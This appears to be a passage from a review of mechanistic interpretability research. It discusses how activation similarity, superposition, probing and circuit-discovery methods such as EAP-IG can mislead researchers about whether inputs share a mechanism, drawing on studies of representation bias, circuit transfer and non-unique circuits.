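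Under some conditions, training can make activation patterns informative about function. Even then, similarities between patterns reflect what the task requires of each input, so they don't establish that the network processes those inputs in the same way.

### Easy features take up more of the activations

Even after ordinary training, the things a network computes don't all take up equal space in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to answer several unrelated questions about the same input through separate outputs. In the simplest experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular number was a 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other numbers was odd.

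In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to answer an easy question and a hard one perfectly on new inputs, and both answers played the same role in its output. To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represented each answer, the researchers calculated how much of the variance in its activations that answer alone could predict. The easy answer predicted over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

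Variance is a squared quantity, so a tenfold difference in variance means that changing the easy answer moves an activation profile about √10, or 3.2, times as far as changing the hard one. K-means with two groups would therefore tend to divide the inputs by the easy answer. Each group would contain both odd and even sums, which is a false grouping with respect to the hard question. Inputs with odd sums would also be split between the groups, which is a missed grouping.

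In the 2024 experiment, the researchers plotted the profiles along their two main directions of variation. The inputs formed two clear clusters, determined entirely by the answer to the easy question. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance there.

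The hard feature was weakly represented, but it still controlled one of the outputs. Pushing the activations along the direction associated with the hard answer flipped that answer for every input, and pushing along the easy direction did the same for the easy answer. Neither push changed the other answer unless it was extremely large. The hard answer needed a smaller push to flip because the activations for odd and even sums were closer together to begin with.

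Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first made the gap smaller. The rest seems to exist because a complicated feature can be computed in many ways, which can spread it over different activation patterns. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of that feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared.

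A feature present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, earlier answers generally took up more variance in the layer before the output. The preference for easy features was not universal. In one experiment, residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could also slightly reverse the preference with some training methods.

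These differences can mislead researchers who compare networks. Representational similarity analysis, like CKA, compares how similarly each of two networks represents pairs of inputs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked most like networks trained on the easy one alone. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave much the same result.

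According to the 2025 article, researchers' conclusions are biased if their methods treat variance as a sign of importance, even though the network really does compute the two features differently. The article also considers why separately trained networks often have similar representations if patterns are a poor guide to computation. The networks might agree mainly on the easiest features, or learning might leave them with few workable alternatives. Ziyin and Chuang's proof supports the second explanation in linear networks. But a high similarity score is consistent with either explanation, so two networks with a high score could still compute harder features very differently.

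Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a much simpler scheme, someone could hide the digits 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 6 and 9 and keeping only the last digit, which gives 9 and 3. Their sum ends in 2, and subtracting both secret numbers from 2 gives −13, which is equivalent to 7 when only the last digit counts. Other secret numbers could have turned 3 and 4 into any other pair of digits. Two runs of the same calculation would then have unrelated patterns, and comparing those patterns would fail to group the runs together. Real homomorphic encryption is usually slow, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits like this may push learning systems towards simpler representations.

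### When one neuron has several meanings

Polysemantic neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Black and colleagues give the example of neuron 233 in a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to dog noses and metal poles, and possibly to boats. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a flagpole could both activate this neuron strongly, although there is presumably little reason for the network to treat them alike.

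One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. In a network with four neurons, each of four features can have its own neuron, or its own direction at right angles to the others, but if there are ten features, some directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Black and colleagues explain how a network can still tell the features apart. In their example, neuron A responds to cat ears, clock faces and car wheels, while neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron can detect cars by responding only when A and B are both active. The table adds made-up activations and an assumed formula for the car neuron, max(0, A + B − 1.5).

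| In the photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | Car neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat ear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock face | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog nose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car wheel | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cat ear and dog nose | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The cat ear and the clock face have identical profiles in A and B, so a researcher who looked only at these neurons would group them together. Neuron A raises the car neuron's input for both, but not enough to activate it, so the shared neuron has no effect on this output for either photograph. In the last row, a photograph of a cat and a dog activates the car neuron just as a wheel does. This is a drawback of superposition, and the network needs other neurons to correct the mistake.

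Superposition mainly leads to false groupings, and the risk depends on how many neurons the researcher compares. Suppose dog noses and metal poles each activate ten neurons equally and share only neuron 233. Grouping by neuron 233 alone would put them together, but the cosine similarity of their full profiles is 0.1, which most clustering methods would treat as weak. Chang and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring several neurons to match, since two unrelated features are unlikely to share all of them.

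A neuron that seems to respond to two unrelated things might be responding to a single property they share, as with the steam locomotives and scuba divers in the activation atlas. The overlap would then be evidence of a shared process.

### Information that the network doesn't need

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a network's activations and information that the network's later computations use. Networks often keep information that their task doesn't require. For example, Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to classify only shape, but could still identify an object's colour and texture from the activations better than chance. If the colour information is strong enough, clustering the activations might group images by colour even though the network doesn't use colour to produce its answer.

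Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested the difference with interventions. They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, such as "([{}])". After "([{", the next closing bracket has to be "}", because the curly bracket opened last. Three brackets are still open at that point, so the depth is 3. Depth alone doesn't determine the closing bracket, since "{[(" also has a depth of 3 but needs ")".

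A probe could estimate depth from the activations, and on harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. But when the researchers removed the directions that the probe had used, the network's accuracy did not fall. When they then blocked attention to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by about 1 point.

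So the network depended on finding the right opening bracket, but it did not need the depth information that the probe had found. If clustering grouped positions by depth, it would wrongly put "([{" with "{[(", even though the network has to retrieve a different bracket for each.

Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys from which the network computes its attention, and the results suggested that information about depth and distance does help to direct attention. Removing one readable version of this information did no harm, but that does not show that the network never used the information. The transformers were also very small, with two layers and one attention head each. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result in models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, where removing the directions found by probes had effects comparable to random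 controls.

Conversely, information can affect the output even when it is hard to read from the activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the activations for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, but a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from those patches, but changing their activations no longer affected the answer. Clustering the last-layer activations by count would therefore produce neat groups of activations that no longer affected the answer, while clustering the middle-layer activations might miss what the images had in common.

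The best layer for finding a group may therefore not explain the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how one language model represents its user's expertise. A probe could read the user's expertise most easily at layer 8, but changing the representation there did not affect the model's behaviour. Changes began to affect behaviour only near layer 36, where the information was much harder to read. The study used only 28 basic conversations, all written by the model, so the exact layers may not carry over to other models.

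## Do groups with shared patterns share a mechanism when tested by intervention?

Activations that are easy to read may not be the ones a network uses, so testing a causal claim about a group of inputs requires an intervention. Researchers usually find the components that seem to produce the output for one group, ablate everything else, and check whether the remaining components still work on other inputs. Several studies from 2026 apply this test to language models. Some groups seem to rely on different components, but the test is harder to interpret because a network can contain several sets of components that each do the same task.

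### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers who look for circuits usually represent a language model as a graph, and a circuit is a small part of that graph. The nodes are the model's attention heads and feedforward blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output. The graph for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges, and the graph for a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million.

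A common way to find a circuit is to compute attribution scores for every edge on each example, average the scores over the examples, and keep the edges with the highest averages. EAP-IG, the method most of these studies use, compares each prompt with a slightly altered version. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the altered prompt replaces the second "John" with a random name, so "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer. An edge's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient averaged over several points between them.

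Averaging the gradient as a neuron's activation rises from 0 to its actual value makes attribution scores more accurate. In the toy layer with an extra ReLU that subtracted 10, N1's score on input A was 14, but ablating N1 lowered the output by only 3. As N1 rises from 0 to 7, the gradient is 0 for the first 79% of the way and 2 for the rest. The average gradient is 0.43, which gives a score of 0.43 × 7 = 3, matching the effect of ablation.

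Faithfulness measures how much of the network's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of the output, C is the circuit, G is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. For language models, m is often the score the model gives the correct answer minus the score it gives a wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated one.

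The original toy layer had the output 2×N1 − N4. The table shows the faithfulness of three possible circuits, with every neuron outside each circuit set to zero.

| Input | Full output | N1 only | N4 only | N1 and N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −5 | −0.40 | 1.40 | 1 |
| D | −8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Faithfulness scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. On input A, N1 alone gives 14 when the full output is 13, because N4 lowers the output and the circuit leaves it out, so the score is above 1. On input C, N1 alone gives 2 when the full output is −5, so the score is negative.

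In this example, the circuit that works for A also works for B and E but fails for C and D, which matches the groups from cosine similarity. A and C have the same on/off pattern, but neither one's circuit works for the other. With different output weights, the result could have matched a different grouping.

In the last column, the circuit with both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 on all five inputs, even though B relies only on N1 and D only on N4. If a researcher put all five inputs in one group and found this circuit, its perfect score would not show that the inputs share a mechanism.

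### Testing a group

A test of whether the members of a group share a mechanism therefore needs several comparisons:

1. Find a circuit using some of the group's members.
2. Measure its faithfulness on the members that were held out.
3. Measure its faithfulness on other groups.
4. Repeat the procedure with random groups of the same sizes.

If the circuit fails on held-out members, it may fit only the examples used to find it, or the group may contain several mechanisms. If it works equally well on every other group, the result provides no evidence that the group has its own mechanism. The random groups show how much circuits differ just because researchers used different examples to find them.

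### One faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that the trap in the toy example also occurs in real models. They used four tasks:

- **Name task:** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification.
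- **Entity binding:** read a list of which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine".
- **Addition:** complete "10 + 50 =" with "60".
- **Sequence completion:** continue a repeated list of names.

The study found one circuit for addition, one for entity binding, and one for a dataset with equal numbers of addition and entity-binding examples. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness on new examples.

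| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the mixed circuit worked on both. It matched the addition circuit on addition and outperformed the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model does both tasks the same way.

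The edges suggest instead that the method mostly combined parts of the two single-task circuits, as in the toy circuit with both N1 and N4. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither.

With EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of tasks and models they tested, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. The mixture didn't need to be balanced. In GPT-2, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of the name task's own circuit when only 30% of the examples came from that task. A slower method that ablates each edge directly also gave a mixed circuit that worked on both tasks, so the effect is not just an error in gradient-based scores.

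A mixed circuit doesn't always score well on both tasks, though. With EAP, a cruder version of the method that doesn't average the gradient, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Testing the circuit on each task separately would have revealed the problem, but averaging over both tasks could have hidden it.

### Do variants of one task share a circuit?

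Few researchers would expect addition and questions about boxes to share a single mechanism, so mixing them is an artificial case. Rai and colleagues therefore made 32 variants of the four tasks. Some changed the wording, some made the task more complex, and some replaced names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". For entity binding, they also varied which of eight boxes the question was about.

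For each pair of variants that differed in one respect, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the random choice of test prompts could explain. The table gives the number of pairs in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | One transferred | Neither transferred |
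|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. This is a problem for the common practice of treating one circuit as the mechanism for every example of a task.

However, the 86 one-way transfers are hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, while the first box's own circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues suggest that in one-way cases, one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Another possibility is that the search found a poor circuit for the first box, since another circuit of the same size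 recovered more of the model's preference for the right answer.

They consider the seven pairs that failed in both directions the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Names and letter labels failed in both directions in all three models, so the failure is less likely to be an accident. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letter labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. Some of this difference may come from how the model encodes and outputs names and letters, even if it uses the same method to determine who received the drink.

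A transferred circuit can also count as "failed" after only a small loss. Over the seven pairs, the transferred circuits scored between 0.39 and 0.96. In the smallest failure, the transferred circuit scored 0.92 and the target's own circuit scored 0.98. The allowance for chance covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of examples used to find the circuits, so some small failures may reflect variation in the search.

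Edge overlap predicted transfer only weakly. The median Jaccard index between the two circuits' edges was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's examples reached only 0.58. Comparing edges alone would not have distinguished the one-way pairs from the two-way pairs.

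### Clustering attribution scores instead of activations

So far, the groups came from the researchers' own descriptions of the tasks. Rai and colleagues also wanted to find groups without labels, so they added a clustering step before the search for circuits. They call the general approach Data-driven Circuit Discovery. Their version of it has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on every example.
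2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute attribution. This gives a list of ones and zeros.
3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation.
4. Cluster the examples with k-means.
5. Find a separate circuit for each cluster.

Differences in neurons that don't affect the output change an input's activation profile but not its attribution scores. Suppose another input to the toy layer has the activation profile (7, 0, 9, 1). Its cosine similarity with A is only 0.52, so clustering by activations might separate the two. But both have attribution scores of (14, 0, 0, −1), because they differ only in N2 and N3, which don't affect the output.

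Attribution scores also depend on which answers the researcher compares. They estimate what makes the model prefer one particular answer to another, so the same activations can have different scores if the researcher chooses a different wrong answer. In EAP-IG, the scores also depend on the altered prompt. Because the scores are only estimates, Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis and test its circuit on new examples.

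The method worked well when a dataset mixed different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2, circuits from the sequence-completion clusters scored well on sequences and near zero on almost all examples of the name task, while circuits from the name-task clusters did the reverse. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well on both tasks, because every random group contained examples of both.

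Separating the tasks is an easy test, since the words in the prompt are enough to distinguish a list of names from a sentence about a shop. Separating variants within a task is harder. For this, Rai and colleagues set the number of k-means clusters to the number of variants, because the gap statistic gave far too many groups, but they did not label which example belonged to which variant.

In the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the clusters matched the variants closely. All of the name-task examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The faithfulness results were less consistent. In four of the seven pairs, different clusters had circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups also showed a boundary between the variants in two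 of the seven pairs, so chance may explain part of this result.

On the other 129 pairs, the clusters did not consistently separate faithfulness better than random groups did. Most of these variants may share a mechanism, or the method may be unable to detect subtle differences. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Clean clusters can also form when circuits are nearly interchangeable. In Llama, k-means perfectly separated sums written as "10 + 50 =" from questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" Yet the circuit for the symbolic sums scored 1.00 on the questions, and the circuit for the questions scored 0.90 on the symbolic sums, close to the 0.93 scored by the sums' own circuit. The clusters reflect a difference in attributions, perhaps in how the model reads the prompt, but the edges sufficient to produce the answer differed little. Not every difference in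 wording produces separate clusters, since k-means did not separate lists of boxes punctuated with commas from lists punctuated with full stops.

These results suggest that clustering by attribution can help find large differences in mechanism. They are much weaker evidence that two clusters have different mechanisms when nobody has tested each cluster's circuit on the other's examples.

### Different answers to the same prompt

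A model can also give several answers to the same prompt. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) looked for groups among such answers in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, 300 ambiguous questions and collected 500 different answers to each.

They described every answer in two ways. One was a semantic embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the answer's meaning. The other was a list of attribution scores for features in the prompt, averaged over the answer's tokens. They obtained the features with transcoders, small networks that approximate a feedforward block using a few active features at a time.

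Their clustering method minimises

H + β[γDₑ + (1 − γ)Dₐ]

where Dₑ is the average difference in meaning between answers and their cluster's centre, and Dₐ is the average difference in attribution. H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises dividing the answers into more groups. The researcher chooses γ to set the balance between meaning and attribution, and β to set how fine the groups should be.

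For example, splitting one cluster into two equal halves raises H from 0 to 0.69. Suppose the split also reduces the quantity in brackets by 0.5. When β is 2, the split is worthwhile because the gain is 1, which exceeds the increase in H. When β is 1, the gain is only 0.5, so the answers stay together. The number of groups depends on β, so there is no single correct number here either.

Cho and colleagues found that answers with similar meanings could have quite different attributions, and vice versa. K-means groups based on either meaning or attribution were often poor groups by the other measure. The combined method had the lowest combined error in 94% of the settings they compared, partly because each k-means baseline minimised only one of the two errors.

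The activations on the prompt depend only on the prompt's text, so they are the same for all 500 answers, and clustering them cannot separate the answers. The attributions differ because they explain different words. A difference in attribution between two paraphrases shows that different features of the prompt supported their particular words, but it does not by itself show that the model reached the same conclusion by different steps.

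Cho and colleagues tested the groups by changing activations along directions taken from a cluster and measuring the model's preference for that cluster's answers. They report that the clusters correspond to factors that can be manipulated this way. Like the results from steering reasoning models, this finding supports a claim about the directions, but it doesn't show that every answer in a cluster depends on the same components.

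### Neurons that fire together

While the studies above group inputs or answers, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, grouped neurons and asked whether those that are active together also have similar effects. They trained three copies of a small convolutional network, one on handwritten digits, one on Japanese characters and one on pictures of clothing. They recorded the activations of 17,280 neurons for almost 10,000 test images, then used UMAP to place neurons with similar activations across the images near each other.

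They coloured the resulting map in three ways. The first showed how strongly each neuron responded to an example image. The second showed how selective each neuron was for a class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over other classes) / (highest class average + average over other classes)

A neuron with an average activation of 9 for trousers and 1 for other clothing has a selectivity of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The third applied a similar formula to the accuracy lost when the researchers ablated a neuron or, in convolutional layers, a whole filter.

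The three colourings gave different groups. The neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active for it, and neither group reliably matched the neurons whose ablation most reduced accuracy on that class. Ablating a few neurons improved accuracy on one class. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither activation nor the effect of a single ablation is enough to establish a neuron's role.

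In the toy layer, N1 and N2 fire together, but only N1 affects the output. Redundancy can also hide a neuron's effect. If two neurons can each perform the same function, removing either one may not reduce performance, but removing both would. Meyes and colleagues ablated single units and random halves of layers, but never a whole group of co-active neurons. Their results show that co-activation is a poor guide to the effects of single units, but not whether a co-active group matters as a whole.

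Their ablations also show that inputs can stay grouped in the hidden layers even when damage to the network makes it misclassify many of them. They removed half of the first-layer units in the network for Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points on one class and by only 0.4 on another. The classes remained about as well separated as before in the later hidden layers, and the misclassified images lost their separate clusters only in the output layer.

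### Consistent circuits are not specific to a task

If a circuit is the mechanism for a task, most of it should recur across examples of that task, and ablating it should reduce performance on that task more than on others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and science questions.

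Each example's circuit consisted of the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of its 1,000 example circuits. Consistency was the average share of an example circuit's nodes that were also in the task circuit.

They did this once with attention heads and feedforward blocks as the nodes, and once with single neurons inside the feedforward blocks. The table gives their results for EAP-IG and for a second method, RelP, which passes relevance backwards through the network much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for image classifiers. The shares are medians. "Extra accuracy lost" is the average accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average lost from ablating other tasks' circuits.

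| Nodes | Method | Share that recurs | Extra accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, circuits were very similar both across examples of the same task and across different tasks. Ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feedforward blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using different neurons within it.

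At the neuron level, the circuits were specific to a task but varied greatly between examples. For most tasks, ablating the few neurons that recurred lowered accuracy much more than ablating random neurons did, but on the name task it left accuracy unchanged.

Whether two examples use "the same components" therefore depends on the size of the components. Two sums might share nearly 90% of their heads and blocks but few of their neurons. Researchers need to state the component size when they make a causal claim, just as they need to state how coarsely they describe the steps when they make a procedural claim. Sparse autoencoder features didn't solve the problem in Gemma-2-2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tried them. Circuits made of these features were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

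The results for heads and blocks can be reconciled with those of Rai and colleagues, whose circuits often failed on other tasks, because the two studies tested different things. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and measured the damage, while Rai and colleagues kept only the circuit and measured what still worked. Removing a block that two tasks share can hurt performance on both, even if each task also needs connections that the other's circuit lacks. Rai and colleagues also compared edges, which can differ between circuits with the same nodes.

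The choice of method affected the circuits even more than the choice of task did. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher who compared an EAP-IG circuit with a RelP circuit could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

### Several circuits can do the same task

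The two methods might disagree because at least one is inaccurate, or because there is more than one circuit to find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the name task. They looked for "sheaves", circuits that must work when everything else outputs zero instead of replacement activations.

One study used gradient-based optimisation to find a sheaf, a small set of edges that could do a name-choosing task and whose removal stopped the rest of the network from doing it. It then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those edges. The first sheaf had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Both sheaves produced the right name in every test example.

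The researchers also report finding 20 good sheaves, which had fewer edges in common as more were found. One sheaf had only three edges, and they could still find good alternatives after excluding any one of them. They argue that several mechanisms for a task coexist when the model runs normally, and that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms.

This conclusion may be too strong. Removing the first sheaf left 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges in place, yet the remaining network chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. So even if a set of edges can do the task when nearly everything else is off, as the second sheaf can, the full network does not necessarily rely on it.

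The search itself could also create this problem, because it selects for success among an enormous number of possible subsets of the network. The measure of success was also lenient, since a sheaf only had to give the correct name a higher probability than the one other name. Three edges can be enough to pass, which suggests that passing doesn't require much of the model's normal computation. Still, the result shows that high accuracy and a small circuit are not enough to identify a unique mechanism.

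Another approach is to study each prompt separately, which avoids averaging over examples that may work differently. Rai and colleagues note that *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also reports several circuits for the name task and argues for prompt-specific circuits, with representative ones chosen to stand for groups. However, researchers still have to decide whether two prompts with different circuits have different mechanisms, or whether the search found two circuits that would each work for either prompt.

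### How non-unique circuits weaken the test

If a group has several faithful circuits, the result of a transfer test can depend on which one the search finds. Suppose a small network outputs the largest of three activations, P, Q and R. The numbers below are made up.

| | P | Q | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

P alone and Q alone each have a faithfulness of 1 on group 1, as do P alone and R alone on group 2. If a search finds P for both groups, the circuits transfer both ways. If it finds Q for group 1 and P for group 2, only P transfers. If it finds Q and R, neither transfers. The same network and inputs can therefore produce all three of the outcomes that Rai and colleagues counted.

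A failed transfer therefore shows only that one particular circuit doesn't work on the other group, and the groups could still share a different circuit. This problem is probably worst when transfer works in only one direction or falls slightly short. A failure is harder to explain this way when it appears in several models, as it did for names and letter labels, although all three of those models could have the same kind of redundancy.

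A researcher can estimate how often the search causes failures by splitting a single group at random, finding a circuit on each half, and testing both circuits on new members of the group and on the other groups. The results for the two circuits should match. The halves differ only by chance, so if only one circuit transfers to another group, a systematic difference between the halves can't be the reason. Repeating the search with a penalty on overlap between circuits, as Chen, Jin and colleagues did, would test more directly whether the result depends on which circuit the search finds.

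Finding one circuit that works on both groups would not show that they share a mechanism, because a circuit can combine two mechanisms. In the table, Q and R together are faithful to both groups, but so is P alone. Comparing the smallest circuits that reach a given faithfulness could help, since two separate mechanisms combined should usually need more edges than a shared one. But current methods don't guarantee finding the smallest circuit, so failing to find a small shared circuit is only weak evidence that none exists.
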